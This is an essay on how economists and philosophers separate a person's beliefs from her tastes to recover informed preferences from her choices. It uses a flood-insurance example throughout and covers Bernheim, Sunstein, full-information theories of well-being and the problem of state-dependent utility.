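# Separating beliefs from preferences to recover informed preferences from choices

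## From what someone chose to what they would choose if informed

Economists mostly infer what people want from what they choose. But choices depend on beliefs as well as values, and some beliefs are false. Someone who turns down a good offer because she has misjudged the odds may still want what it would bring her. Economists, and more recently machine learning researchers, have tried to account for such errors by separating a person's beliefs from her values, correcting the beliefs, and working out what she would then have chosen.

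A householder can buy a year of flood cover for 200 that pays 1,000 after a flood. Compared with going without it, she gains 800 if there is a flood and loses 200 if there isn't.

| | Flood | No flood |
|---|---|---|
| Buy cover | +800 | −200 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 |

She declines. Suppose the true chance of a flood is 30%, she believes it is 10%, and she values money equally whether or not the flood comes. Given her belief, buying is worth 0.1 × 800 − 0.9 × 200 = −100 to her, so declining makes sense. At the true chance, buying is worth 0.3 × 800 − 0.7 × 200 = +100, so she would buy if she were informed.

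### Choices, beliefs and tastes

A *choice* is the part an observer can see: the option someone took, and the options she passed over. Her *belief* is the probability she gives to each possible state of the world, in this case 10% to a flood and 90% to a dry year. Her *taste* is how much she values the outcomes, and economists write it as a utility function, a rule that attaches a number to each outcome. Expected utility joins belief and taste. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines it, for an option $A$, as

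$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

where $U(o)$ is the utility of outcome $o$ and $P_A(o)$ is the probability of that outcome if she takes $A$. A person who follows the theory picks the option with the highest total. The −100 and +100 above are expected utilities, counting one unit of money as one unit of utility.

Predicting a choice under a corrected belief requires utilities that measure how strongly the person prefers one outcome to another, which is much harder to find out than how they rank the outcomes. In the encyclopedia's example, a walker decides whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Suppose she assigns a utility of 10 to staying dry with her hands free, 5 to staying dry with an umbrella to carry, and 0 to getting wet. Taking the umbrella then scores 5 and leaving it scores 4. If the utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, the outcomes stay in the same order, but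 taking the umbrella scores 4 and leaving it scores 4.4.

*Revealed preference* infers preferences from choices. In the simplest version, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences, X is at least as good as Y for a person if she chooses X from some set of options that also contains Y. Bernheim (2008) explains in *Behavioral Welfare Economics* that, when her choices meet a standard consistency condition, saying she has revealed a strict preference for X over Y amounts to saying that she picks X, and not Y, when offered both. For the householder, the method yields a preference for going without cover. That preference may well predict what she will do next year if nobody tells her the odds, but it fails as a guide to what would serve her, and acting on it has an expected cost of 100.

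The philosopher Daniel Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, turns this into an objection to revealed preference as such. A person can pick y while preferring x because she falsely believes that x is unavailable. Hausman argues that an observer who knows nothing of her beliefs can infer neither her preferences from her choices nor her choices from her preferences. This hardly matters when someone chooses between two sweets, since she knows what she is getting, but it matters a lot when she chooses a degree course, because her choice depends on what she thinks the course will lead to. The same is true of insurance, since hardly anyone wants a policy for its own sake.

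### The three steps

An *informed preference* is how a person would rank the options given their own tastes and correct information. For the householder, correct information means the true 30%, though a stricter definition would require her to know whether the flood is coming. Recovering an informed preference takes three steps.

1. **Decompose the choices.** Find a belief and a taste that together reproduce what the person did. For the householder, a 10% chance of flood and an equal value for money in both states will do it.
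2. **Replace the belief.** Put 30% where the 10% was and leave the taste alone.
3. **Recompute the choice.** Buying now has an expected utility of +100 against 0 for declining, so her informed preference is to buy.

The first step needs an assumption beyond the choices themselves. In the example, the assumption was that the householder values money equally whether or not there is a flood. Her refusal does not confirm this, since someone who knew the true odds but cared less about money after a flood could refuse the same policy.

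Even under that assumption, one refusal is weak evidence of what she believes. The cover breaks even at a 20% chance of flood, so her refusal shows only that she thinks the chance is below 20%. The figure of 10% has to come from elsewhere, perhaps from asking her. A false belief also doesn't always lead to a choice that needs correcting. If the true chance were 15%, buying would be worth −50, so she would be right to decline even though she had underestimated the risk.

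The economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin argue in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008) that the first step can work because people err in systematic ways and what they do still bears a strong relation to what they are trying to achieve, so an analyst who understands the error can work back to the aim. They illustrated this with fruit in a shorter paper of 2007. A person has just watched a coin land heads three times. She could have a gamble that pays 5 oranges on heads and 5 apples on tails, but she prefers one that pays 4 apples on heads and 4 oranges on tails. She gets one less piece of fruit whichever way the coin falls, which looks perverse. Her bets for money, however, suggest that she thinks tails is "due" after a run of heads, an error known as the gambler's fallacy. Given that belief, her choice makes sense, because she is giving up a piece of fruit to have the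 oranges on the side she expects to come up. Kőszegi and Rabin conclude that she likes oranges more than apples and would take oranges if no coin were involved. An analyst who insisted that she knew the coin was fair would have had to explain her choice by inventing a taste for betting on changes.

### Judging outcomes and judging the means to them

Correcting a choice is a middle course between taking it at face value and overriding it, and it needs a reason for trusting one part of a person's judgment while distrusting another. Douglas Bernheim offered one in a 2016 paper, which begins from three premises that standard welfare economics takes for granted:

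- Each of us is the best judge of our own well-being.
- Coherent, stable preferences govern our judgments.
- Those preferences guide our choices, and when we choose we seek to benefit ourselves.

With these, an economist can replace a question about what is good for someone with one about behaviour. If a policy will lead a woman called Norma to eat a salad instead of a sandwich, the economist can find out whether she is better off by asking which she would choose.

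Behavioural economists have documented many poor choices, which seem to count against the first premise. Bernheim replies that the critics conflate two kinds of judgment. A *direct judgment* concerns outcomes that a person cares about for their own sake. An *indirect judgment* concerns options that lead to those outcomes. For example, Norma has two closed boxes, a red one containing apples and a yellow one containing pears. She looked inside both earlier, but misremembers the yellow box as containing bananas. She prefers bananas to apples and apples to pears, so she takes the yellow box and gets pears, although she would have preferred the apples in the red box.

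Norma chose badly because she had a false belief about what was in a box. That belief doesn't affect her ranking of apples, bananas and pears, which doesn't depend on which box holds which fruit. The ranking is also what makes her choice of the yellow box a mistake, so an analyst who discarded it along with the choice would have no standard by which she had chosen badly. Similarly, the householder's valuation of money in a flood and in a dry year is a direct judgment, while her view that the cover is not worth 200 is indirect, because it depends on a belief about the river. The second step therefore changes the belief and keeps the taste as it was.

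If the analyst thinks that Norma likes apples too much, Bernheim regards this as a difference of opinion about what makes a good life, with no objective reason to prefer the analyst's opinion to Norma's.

The distinction between direct and indirect judgments is less firm than the box example suggests. Bernheim admits that if Norma ultimately wants the pleasure of eating, then fruit is itself a means, and even a choice between open boxes is indirect. He answers that someone familiar enough with all three fruits will still choose correctly between them. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2020), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, thinks this admission weakens the distinction much more than Bernheim allows. A box is a means to an apple, an apple to a good snack, and a snack to a good afternoon or a good life. If the ends are described abstractly enough, nearly every judgment becomes indirect, and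 a promise to respect direct judgments commits a regulator to very little.

Familiarity may not be enough either. Kőszegi and Rabin cite an experiment in which Louis Giordano and colleagues asked heroin addicts to put a money value on receiving a dose of buprenorphine, a heroin substitute, on a given future occasion. Those who were satiated when asked valued the dose significantly less than those who were deprived, although the occasion was the same and all of them were long-time addicts. If people with that much experience misjudge how strong a craving will be, having eaten plenty of pears protects against such mistakes less than Bernheim suggests.

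Sunstein's objection probably undermines the labels more than the procedure. An analyst can decide where outcomes begin, say at money in each state, and treat everything before that point as belief. But suppose the householder doesn't worry about floods because she wrongly imagines she would cope easily with a ruined ground floor. An analyst who draws the line at money will count this error as part of her taste, so the second step won't correct it.

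Sunstein would replace the first premise with a working presumption that a person knows best what is good for her, so long as she has the relevant facts and no serious bias is distorting her choice. Evidence that her ends serve her badly could still rebut it. Bernheim defers only to direct judgments and correctly informed indirect ones, and he drops the second premise. He thinks people form an overall judgment when they have to choose, rather than consulting a ranking they already have, and may weigh things differently on different occasions. On that view, an informed preference is whatever a person would choose given the right facts, and it may vary from one occasion to the next.

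### Who needs the recomputed choice

To judge how well a policy serves the people it affects, analysts need to know what those people would choose if informed. Mulder (2021), in *Mismeasuring Risk*, studied high-risk homes that outdated elevation data and risk models had misclassified as low-risk for flooding. Their owners underestimated their flood risk, spent less on protecting their homes, and bought less insurance, even though the misclassification substantially lowered their premiums. They more likely bought less because they believed the classification than because they cared less about being insured, since there is little reason for outdated elevation data to pick out people with unusual tastes. Inferring preferences from purchases alone would miss the role of these mistaken beliefs and suggest that the owners cared less about insurance.

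Without an accident of that kind, the two explanations are hard to tell apart. Resources' *Why Don't More People Buy Flood Insurance* describes a survey of floodplain homeowners in Anne Arundel County, Maryland, conducted to learn whether those who go without insurance are too optimistic or have a more rational reason. An early finding from 236 responses was that people who had been through a flood thought another was significantly more likely than other homeowners did. This is equally consistent with the other homeowners being too optimistic and with the flooded houses standing on lower ground.

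Regulators face the same problem with cars. Many buyers pass over the more fuel-efficient model. Sunstein points out that they may be neglecting the fuel savings, or may have considered them and cared more about size or power. If buyers neglected the savings, a fuel-economy rule saves them money they would have wanted to save, and those savings count among its benefits. If they cared more about size or power, the rule takes away a car they had good reason to prefer. Sunstein suspects that neglect plays a part, but acknowledges that this is a hunch rather than evidence.

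Engineers run into the problem when they build AI systems that learn a person's goals from her behaviour instead of from written instructions. If such a system assumes that the householder knows the odds, it can explain her refusal only by inferring that money after a flood matters less to her, and it stores that as her goal. If it were then put in charge of her insurance, it would keep declining the cover even when its own forecast correctly put the chance of flood at 30%. Better information about the river cannot help, because the error is in the system's record of what she wants.

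## Deciding what counts as informed

The householder's informed preference was to buy the cover, because "informed" meant knowing that the true chance of a flood was 30%. An analyst could require less knowledge than that, or much more, and the informed preference would change.

### Four standards

Suppose her only evidence is an official flood map, years out of date, that puts the chance of a flood at 10%. Under the least demanding standard, her beliefs only have to fit the evidence she already had. They do, so her refusal counts as informed. If the analyst instead replaces her belief with the correct probability, she buys the cover. If he uses the actual outcome, and the coming year is dry, she declines again because the cover would cost her 200 and pay nothing.

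Under a different kind of standard, she counts as informed only if she is vividly acquainted with each outcome, as she would be with a flood after living through one. Suppose she would learn from the flood that money in the weeks afterwards is worth three times as much to her as money in a dry year. Buying is then worth 0.1 × 3 × 800 − 0.9 × 200 = +60 to her, even if she still believes the chance of a flood is 10%.

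| What "informed" requires | Chance of flood used | Value of buying | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs that fit her own evidence (the old map) | 10% | −100 | Decline |
| The correct probability | 30% | +100 | Buy |
| The actual outcome (a dry year) | 0% | −200 | Decline |
| Acquaintance with a flood, old belief kept | 10% | +60 | Buy |

Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, counts a choice as mistaken only if it rests on a view of the options that conflicts with information available to the chooser. This is a fair test of whether she made a mistake, but it doesn't reliably show what would serve her. The homeowners in Mulder's study, whose houses were wrongly classified as low-risk, made no mistake by this test if they simply believed the classification. Yet better information about their risk would probably have changed what they bought.

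Judging choices by the actual outcome has the opposite fault. If the true probability of a flood is 30%, seven in ten buyers will see no flood that year, and by this standard all seven chose wrongly, although none of them could have known. The standard makes more sense when the fact already exists and someone could look it up, as with Norma's boxes of fruit. In that case it gives the same answer as using the correct probability, because the probability that the yellow box contains pears is 1.

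For risks like floods, the correct probability seems like the sensible default. But the 30% is only hydrologists' best estimate, and a better model of the river might change it.

In *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, the philosopher Roberto Fumagalli (2025) sorts preferences by how much they require of the person. *Actual* preferences are the ones she has. *Informed* preferences are ones she can form from accurate information and considered judgment. *Ideal* preferences are those she would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive ability. He thinks the amount of information that informed preferences require may vary with the person and the choice. This is reasonable, but the analyst must then decide how much to require, and data can't settle that. Critics whom Fumagalli quotes call the idea of complete information "inescapably normative", and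 judging by the table, they could say the same of the less demanding standards.

### The fully informed self

Between 1979 and 1986, the philosophers Richard Brandt and Peter Railton and the economist John Harsanyi defended versions of the most demanding standard. Brandt and Railton used it as an account of a person's good. The argument has four premises, and Railton added the fourth.

1. What is good for a person must connect with what she herself cares about. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, a critic of these accounts, finds this attraction undeniable: if her good had nothing to do with her motives, why would she take an interest in it?
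2. What she actually wants can fail to benefit her. In an example from Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, a woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that the two of them are incompatible.
3. The fault lies in what she doesn't know, so the wants that count are those she would have if she knew. Harsanyi asked for all the relevant facts and the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. Brandt measured utility by how far a life satisfies the desires of the person's fully informed self.
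4. The informed self should choose on behalf of the actual one. In the wording of Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, something is good for me, on Railton's account, if and only if my fully informed self, contemplating my situation, would want me to want it.

An example in Thoma's *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2020) shows why the fourth premise is needed. Someone who knew everything publicly available might have no further desire to read or learn, but that doesn't mean reading is no good to her now. On Railton's version, her informed self can have no interest in reading and still want her uninformed self to read.

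Full information of this kind requires more than knowing facts and odds. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's work, explains that the person has to understand, imaginatively as well as intellectually, the various ways her life might go. The informed self therefore knows the correct probability and the actual outcome, and is acquainted with every outcome, three conditions that the table listed separately.

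This is a problem even in the householder's case. Her informed self would know that the coming year will be dry, and would presumably want her to skip the insurance. But Shemmer argues that an informed self cannot want her to want something that would be irrational for her to want, so its advice is limited by what it could reliably convey to her. If nobody can tell her that the year will be dry, wanting to go uninsured at 30% remains irrational for her, given her tastes, and her informed self has to recommend buying insurance. Applied this way, Shemmer's restriction brings the most demanding standard close to one that requires only correct probabilities.

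Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the whole approach is unworkable because no single viewpoint can take in everything it requires. The essayist Gwern, in *Against utilitarianism*, lays out the argument in steps. Some experiences teach things that nobody can learn at second hand, so an evaluator who wants to compare life as a monk with life as a trader has to live both. If she lives them one after the other and keeps her memories, the second is no longer the life she set out to judge, since a monk who remembers twenty years of trading is not living the life of a monk who has never traded. If she forgets each life before starting the next, she may rank them differently from inside each one, and she has no neutral position from which to judge which ranking is right. In a passage that Murphy (1999) quotes, Sobel adds that the limitations which full information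 removes are part of what makes people able to value things as they do.

Gwern replies that the argument assumes an evaluator who must never err. No agent following any moral theory could meet that demand, so the objection would count against every moral theory. An evaluator who may be a little wrong can also do without some of the information. This seems right, though it means the account no longer requires full information. That matters little for most choices an economist studies. To decide about a 200 premium, the householder needs the odds and perhaps some idea of what a flood is like, but not a survey of all her possible lives. Sobel's objection remains strong for decisions such as emigrating or entering a monastery, where the options are whole lives.

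Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, argues that even if the informed self were possible, an actual person might not recognise her judgments as authoritative. Loeb similarly holds that the informed counterpart would be so different from the actual person that even her motives on that person's behalf would be irrelevant. Railton's adviser only partly answers this objection. She no longer confuses her own interests with those of the person she advises, which Sobel has called a step in the right direction, but she still has to weigh that person's interests by some set of values, which a lifetime's worth of extra experience may have changed.

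One of Rosati's objections is that the account identifies a person with her current motives, and so cannot properly address what kind of person to be. Beaulieu replies in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that those motives include her personal ideals. This helps someone who already wants to become braver or more patient, but does little for someone whose ideals the new information would replace.

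The philosopher David Enoch, whom a reader quotes in a comment on Gwern's essay, raises a further challenge by asking why anyone should idealize preferences at all. People put fresh batteries in a watch because they want its reading to track the time, which doesn't depend on the reading. If the reading determined the correct time, a flat battery would be no defect. Similarly, if a person's preferences make things good for her, it is unclear what better information would correct.

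Correcting the householder's belief is easy to justify because the chance of a flood does not depend on what she thinks it is. Her belief, like the watch, can be wrong. It is harder to defend correcting her taste. If nothing outside her settles how much money after a flood should matter to her, an analyst who tries to improve that valuation by acquainting her with floods must answer Enoch's challenge. He can do so if her valuation rests on a mistaken picture of what a flood is like, since that picture is also a belief. His answer is weaker if the experience only changes her into someone with different tastes.

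### Tastes that information changes, and tastes it leaves in place

Experience can inform people, but it can also change their feelings in ways the facts don't support. Someone who has never tried pineapple but would love it learns from the first bite how it tastes and that she likes it. Someone who watches hours of footage of flooded houses may also learn something, but she may come to fear water more than the facts about her own river justify. In both cases, the analyst sees a choice change after exposure to information.

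This matters for the second of the three steps, which replaces the belief and leaves the taste alone. If telling the householder the true odds also changes how much she cares about money after a flood, the recomputed choice can differ from the one she would make once told. An experiment that gives people information records only the choice they make once told. Thoma suggests that in such cases the reasoning should begin from the person's current interests and should not alter the fundamental ones. This rule suits the three steps well, but it requires that when someone tours flooded houses and comes back with new priorities, the analyst set those priorities aside and keep only what the person learned about the houses.

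Adapted tastes cause the opposite problem. The usual example, which Jon Elster took from Aesop, is the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. If the fox still likes sweet grapes and only believes that these are sour, correcting his belief will make him want them. But if he has stopped liking grapes of any kind after years of being unable to reach them, he will not want these even when he learns that they are sweet and can reach them.

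The same thing could happen to the householder. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that choosing can itself change tastes: people tend to think better of what they picked and worse of what they turned down, mainly when they had no firm preference beforehand. Suppose she has declined flood cover for ten years because of the old map, and now takes so much pride in needing no insurer that giving this up would be as bad for her as losing 150. With the correct 30%, buying is now worth 100 − 150 = −50. The three steps therefore give declining as her informed preference, although she would never have acquired the pride without the false belief.

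Limited options, like false beliefs, can shape people's tastes. Kanwal and Tran cite feminist and critical race scholarship arguing that inequalities of power systematically shape what people want in areas such as work, care and risk. A woman who learned early that certain careers were closed to her may have no interest in them by the time they open. Learning that they have opened would then correct her belief without reviving her interest.

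One remedy would be to ask what she would have wanted if her beliefs had been right and her options wider from the start. But this needs a theory of how tastes form, which we can't get from her choices or current beliefs. It also risks discrediting every taste, since every taste has a history, and people may be glad of the ones that hardship gave them. Bernheim describes an economist who notices that a man called Norman never orders salad, and theorises that he really prefers it but orders other things out of habit. If no setting would lead Norman to choose salad, Bernheim suspects that the economist has invented the preference. The same suspicion applies to the claim that the fox still wants grapes deep down.

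Adaptation therefore limits what belief correction can do. Fumagalli mentions it as one reason for not relying on actual preferences, but his requirements of accurate information and consistency would not exclude adapted preferences, because the fox that no longer wants grapes has accurate information about them and consistent preferences.

### Whether there is a ranking to recover

Other critics doubt that there must be an informed ranking to find. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) examine what Hausman calls preference purification, the attempt to reconstruct the preferences people would have acted on if their reasoning had not gone wrong. Their examples include Sunstein and Thaler's case for nudges and Kőszegi and Rabin's method of correcting beliefs. They argue that such work treats a person as a rational agent that knows what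 it wants but is sealed inside a psychological shell that distorts its choices.

The leading cases involve no false belief. In one experiment, students who could choose between a coffee mug and a sum of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who received the mug first and could then sell it back valued it at $7.12. Both groups could leave with the same things. It seems silly for being handed a mug to more than double its worth, but we can't conclude from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

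Better reasoning may not settle what a person's informed preference is. Infante and colleagues illustrate this with SuperReasoner, an imaginary version of an ordinary man, Joe, with unlimited attention, information, intelligence and self-control. Joe takes whichever of cake and fruit is at the front of the cafeteria counter. SuperReasoner knows everything about the health benefits of fruit and the pleasures of cake, but he has Joe's feelings, and he may still find neither option better all things considered. If so, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking the one in front. He could make himself consistent by picking one arbitrarily and sticking to it, but that would be poor evidence of what Joe had wanted all along.

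Hausman objected that if Joe cares about his health and regrets his sugar binges, we can say he prefers fruit without assuming an inner agent. In *‘On the Econ within’*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) reply that Joe might regret the cake when he looks in the mirror, yet in the cafeteria he would regret having too little money to buy it. He weighs health against small pleasures in both places but reaches different conclusions. Calling the Joe at the mirror the real one assumes that he has a capacity to weigh these things correctly whatever his surroundings. They say that this capacity is all they meant by an inner rational agent, and that there is no general reason to expect it to exist.

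This does less damage to the correction of false beliefs than the inclusion of Kőszegi and Rabin might suggest. Infante and colleagues accept that people make a mistake when confusing tariffs lead them to pay more than they need to for identical energy, because the tariffs can be ranked objectively by price. The householder's case is partly similar, since her 10% estimate is wrong whatever her feelings are. But facts about the river can't establish that buying is better than declining, and the final step still relies on her having a stable way of trading off money in a flood against money in a dry year.

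Suppose she weights a unit of the premium twice as heavily as a unit of gain when a leaflet describes the premium as a loss, but equally when the leaflet describes it as the price of protection. At the correct 30%, the first leaflet gives 0.3 × 800 − 0.7 × 400 = −40 and the second gives +100. She now has the correct belief but two informed preferences, one for each leaflet. On this objection, correcting her belief is still sound, but it need not lead to a single answer.

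Bernheim shares much of this doubt, although he is one of the economists Infante and colleagues discuss. He thinks people probably form an overall judgment only when a choice or a survey question calls for one. Experiments on *preference reversal* fit this view well. For some pairs of options, people tend to pick one when asked to choose, but put a higher price on the other when asked to price each. Neither question is obviously biased. If people were answering from a ranking they already had, it would be odd for the form of the question to matter so much.

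Some critics think this undermines the whole project, because without preferences that exist before the choice, nothing can show that the choice was wrong. Thoma answers that a choice can also be judged by the person's desires about features of the options, such as staying healthy or enjoying her lunch, which she can have before she has combined them into a ranking. A choice is mistaken if it serves those desires badly. If the desires are too vague to favour either option, there is no fact about which one she prefers.

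Thoma also poses a dilemma for anyone who still insists on hidden preferences. If these preferences are real mental states, then every inconsistent choice means someone is acting against her own better judgment, which is hard to believe of the students with the mugs. If they are only what she would want in ideal circumstances, we may learn little from them about what she wants now. Thoma's solution seems the best available, and it fits belief correction closely. Given Norma's tastes in fruit, choosing the yellow box is a mistake, whether or not she had ever ranked the boxes.

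### Fumagalli's defence

Fumagalli defends the view that satisfying informed preferences is what makes a person's life go well, replying to these critics and several others. He first gives up the version that Sobel and Rosati attack, which appeals to ideal preferences and which he calls extreme and untenable. This is a sensible concession, and it means he avoids their objections without refuting them.

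He argues that accurate information and consistency are conditions on preferences, not on the process that produced them. An analyst can check whether a person's preferences rest on true beliefs, and whether they are transitive (someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C), without assuming that the person has an inner rational agent. Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above*, defends purification similarly, by distinguishing the structure of a person's attitudes from how she reasons.

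The reply is right that the conditions require no hidden agent. But that alone doesn't answer Infante and his co-authors, who had already said that by "agent" they meant only the capacity for judgments that don't depend on context. Fumagalli's further concession that informed preferences may be partly inconsistent meets their objection. He cites Bernheim's practice of leaving the matter undecided when choices conflict and no demonstrable mistake explains the conflict. Fumagalli can therefore accept that the householder with two leaflets has no single informed preference about the cover. But Sunstein and Thaler's cafeteria director wants to know whether Joe really prefers fruit, so the director can't accept an undecided answer.

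He adds that satisfying well-informed and consistent preferences tends to leave people better off. Someone with intransitive preferences, for example, can be led through a series of trades to a sure loss. This argument supports correcting the householder's 10%, which costs her 100 a year on average. It doesn't help choose between the two mug values, because a person who always values a mug at $3.12 is as consistent as one who always values it at $7.12.

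Fumagalli answers the objection that analysts cannot reconstruct informed preferences in practice by pointing out that they have more evidence than choices alone. They can use eye tracking to see which options people looked at, or ask factual questions to check whether people understood. When answers vary with the framing, an analyst can still report a range, such as $3 to $5 for the price someone will accept for an object. He also cites experiments in which people revised intransitive choices once they noticed them. These points make reconstruction credible in favourable cases. His claim that inconsistency is rarely bad enough to prevent reconstruction is empirical, and he supports it with examples rather than a count of cases.

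Fumagalli's thesis depends most on his least convincing reply. Hausman and others object that what a person would prefer with good information is a separate question from what is good for her. For example, a parent might knowingly prefer to suffer some harm in her child's place, and getting her wish would not obviously make her better off. Fumagalli replies that many cases are uncontested and that rival theories have disputed cases of their own. Both points are true, but neither shows that his theory gets the disputed cases right.

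Belief correction may not need such a strong thesis. An analyst could treat the householder's preferences as evidence of what is good for her and say that a preference based on a false probability is weak evidence. Heutel (2024), in *Behavioral economics and the evidential defense of welfare economics*, argues that treating preferences as evidence doesn't justify purifying them of behavioural anomalies. That seems a serious difficulty in the mug case, where nobody knows which valuation is better evidence, but less serious in the flood map case, where the analyst can say which figure is wrong.

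Finally, Fumagalli resists replacing preferences with desires, as Thoma proposes. He says that desires can be vague too, and that anyone who relies on them must also decide whether to use actual, informed or ideal ones. That is a fair complaint, but the two positions may be closer than they sound. To call a preference mistaken, Thoma needs to compare it with some other attitude the person holds. Fumagalli allows for something similar when he cites Hausman's "basic" preferences, which don't depend on beliefs about what the options are like or lead to. For the householder, that attitude is how much she values money in a flood and in a dry year. The analyst can call her refusal a mistake only if he can find this out.

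## What a rational chooser's choices cannot show

An analyst who wants to know how the householder values money in a flood could try observing more of her choices. Suppose he can offer her any bet that pays one amount if there is a flood in the coming year and another if the year stays dry. She maximises expected utility and makes no mistakes in choosing. She will give up a dollar in a dry year only if she gets at least nine dollars in a flood. In her decisions, then, a dollar in a flood counts one ninth as much as a dollar in a dry year.

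On Reading A, the familiar explanation, she thinks a flood has a 10% chance and values money equally whether or not it happens. A dollar after a flood and a dollar otherwise therefore count in the ratio 0.1 to 0.9, which is one ninth. On Reading B, she correctly thinks the chance is 30%, but a dollar after a flood is worth only 7/27 (roughly a quarter) as much to her as a dollar otherwise, perhaps because she would live with her sister until the house dried out and the shops would be shut. The ratio is then 0.3 × 7/27 to 0.7, which is also one ninth.

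Economists call the utility in Reading B *state-dependent*, because the same prize is worth more in some states of the world than in others. *Risk aversion with two risks for state-dependent utilities* (2026) cites arguments that state-dependent utility describes insurance decisions more realistically than utility that ignores the state. Baccelli (2015) points out in *Do bets reveal beliefs?* that insurance economists commonly let utility depend on a person's health.

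### Why every bet fits both readings

A rational chooser maximises expected utility, so her bets depend only on the product of probability and utility in each state. An analyst can therefore multiply the probability of a state by some factor and divide the utility of everything in that state by the same factor without changing any of the products.

To get from Reading A to Reading B, we multiply the probability of a flood by 27/7 and divide the value of a dollar in a flood by 27/7. The probabilities of a flood and of no flood are then 27/70 and 63/70, which add up to 9/7 instead of 1, so we divide both by 9/7 to get 30% and 70%. This division shrinks every option's score in the same proportion, so it can't change which one scores highest. A bet that pays x in a flood and y otherwise scores 0.1x + 0.9y on Reading A and seven ninths of that on Reading B. The flood cover scores −100 on Reading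 A and about −78 on Reading B, so she declines it on both.

The general proof, which Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, sets out, takes one line. Let $p(s)$ be her probability for state $s$, and $u(f(s))$ the utility of what option $f$ pays there. Take any other probabilities $q(s)$, so long as no state has a probability of zero. Then

$$\sum_s p(s)\,u(f(s)) = \sum_s q(s)\left[\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}\,u(f(s))\right]$$

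The right-hand side is the expected utility of someone with beliefs $q$ and the state-dependent utility in brackets. Because the two sides are equal for every option, we could not tell the two people apart by their choices. Even a householder who thought a flood 99% likely could make the same choices, provided that a dollar after a flood was worth 1/891 as much to them as a dollar without one. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) extends the result to choices between policies in a model more general than standard expected utility, where any two pairings of probability and utility with the same product also generate the same choices.

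A rational chooser's choices among gambles that pay out only in a flood can show how cautious she is with money after one, because the flood's probability affects all those gambles alike. She must also think a flood possible, because she accepts some bets on one. Baccelli argues that we can't safely conclude anything else about her beliefs from her bets, not even which state she thinks more likely.

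Both readings predict her bets equally well, so some theorists have held that the difference between them doesn't matter. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, replies that people want to know beliefs for other reasons. An investor asks a property expert about future house prices to guide her own decisions, not to guess whether the expert will buy a house. An analyst also needs to know beliefs to correct a choice. Under Reading A, the householder would buy the policy if she believed the true probability of 30%, but under Reading B she already believes it and still declines. An analyst who picks the wrong reading will either recommend a policy she has good reason to refuse or leave her without one she would want.

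### Giving her evidence, and giving her a number

The analyst might try to separate the readings by giving her new evidence. Suppose a river gauge issues a warning that is three times as likely before a flood year as before a dry one, and she knows this. By Bayes' rule, the warning triples her odds of a flood, whatever they were. Her odds rise from 1:9 to 1:3 on Reading A, a probability of 25%, and from 3:7 to 9:7 on Reading B, a probability of about 56%.

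Those beliefs are very different, but she would make the same bets under either. On both readings, a dollar in a flood now counts one third as much as a dollar otherwise, and she buys the cover. Both readings also predict that she will start to buy once the evidence is more than 2.25 times as likely before a flood as otherwise.

We can tell the two readings apart by setting her belief to a known value. Suppose she trusts the hydrologists completely and they tell her that the chance of a flood is 30%. On Reading A, her belief rises from 10% to 30%, and she will now give up a dollar she would get if there is no flood for about $2.33 if there is one. On Reading B, she already believed the chance was 30%, so she still wants $9.

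| | Reading A | Reading B |
|---|---|---|
| Her belief in a flood | 10% | 30% |
| Worth of a dollar after a flood | 1 | 7/27 |
| Value of buying | −100 | −78 |
| Belief after the gauge's warning | 25% | 56% |
| Value of buying after the warning | +50 | +29 |
| Value of buying with her belief set at 30% | +100 | −78 |

However, the analyst has to be sure that the chooser adopted the hydrologists' figure. If Reading A is right but she distrusts them and still believes 10%, she will also keep asking for nine dollars. Baccelli reports a proof that preferences under a single imposed belief are not enough to identify a person's beliefs uniquely. The calculation above gives a unique answer only because it assumes that she adopted the 30% as her own belief and that hearing it did not change her taste.

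### Savage's constant prizes

All this seems to conflict with a 1954 theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage, who proved that if a person's choices meet certain conditions, those choices fit expected utility with exactly one set of probabilities. For the householder, Savage's method gives a probability of 10%.

The method relies on constant prizes, options that pay the same in every state, such as 100 dollars whether or not there is a flood. Under one of Savage's conditions, a chooser who prefers 100 dollars to 50 outright must also prefer 100 to 50 when the money comes only in a flood. Under another, if she would rather win 100 dollars in a dry year than in a flood, she must have the same preference for any other prize. The method then infers that she thinks the state in which she would rather win is more likely. But that follows only if winning is worth the same to her in both states.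 If money matters less to her after a flood, she has another reason to prefer winning in a dry year.

The conditions rule out some people whose tastes vary with the state, but not the householder, who satisfies both on either reading. Baccelli shows which people they rule out with a story that Robert Aumann put to Savage in a letter. Mr Smith's wife faces an operation that will either cure her or kill her, and an observer tries to learn from his bets how likely he thinks she is to survive. Suppose he thinks her chance of survival is 50%.

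If his wife's death would make him more cautious, so that x dollars were worth only √x to him, his bets would show that something was wrong. Suppose she has a 50% chance of dying, and he can bet either on her death or on an event that has a 10% chance and can happen only if she survives. For a prize of 100 dollars he prefers to bet on the 10% event, which has an expected utility of 10 against 5. For nine dollars he prefers to bet on her death, which has an expected utility of 1.5 against 0.9. This violates the condition that the size of the prize shouldn't affect which bet he prefers. A husband who would turn ascetic and want less money if his wife died violates the other condition.

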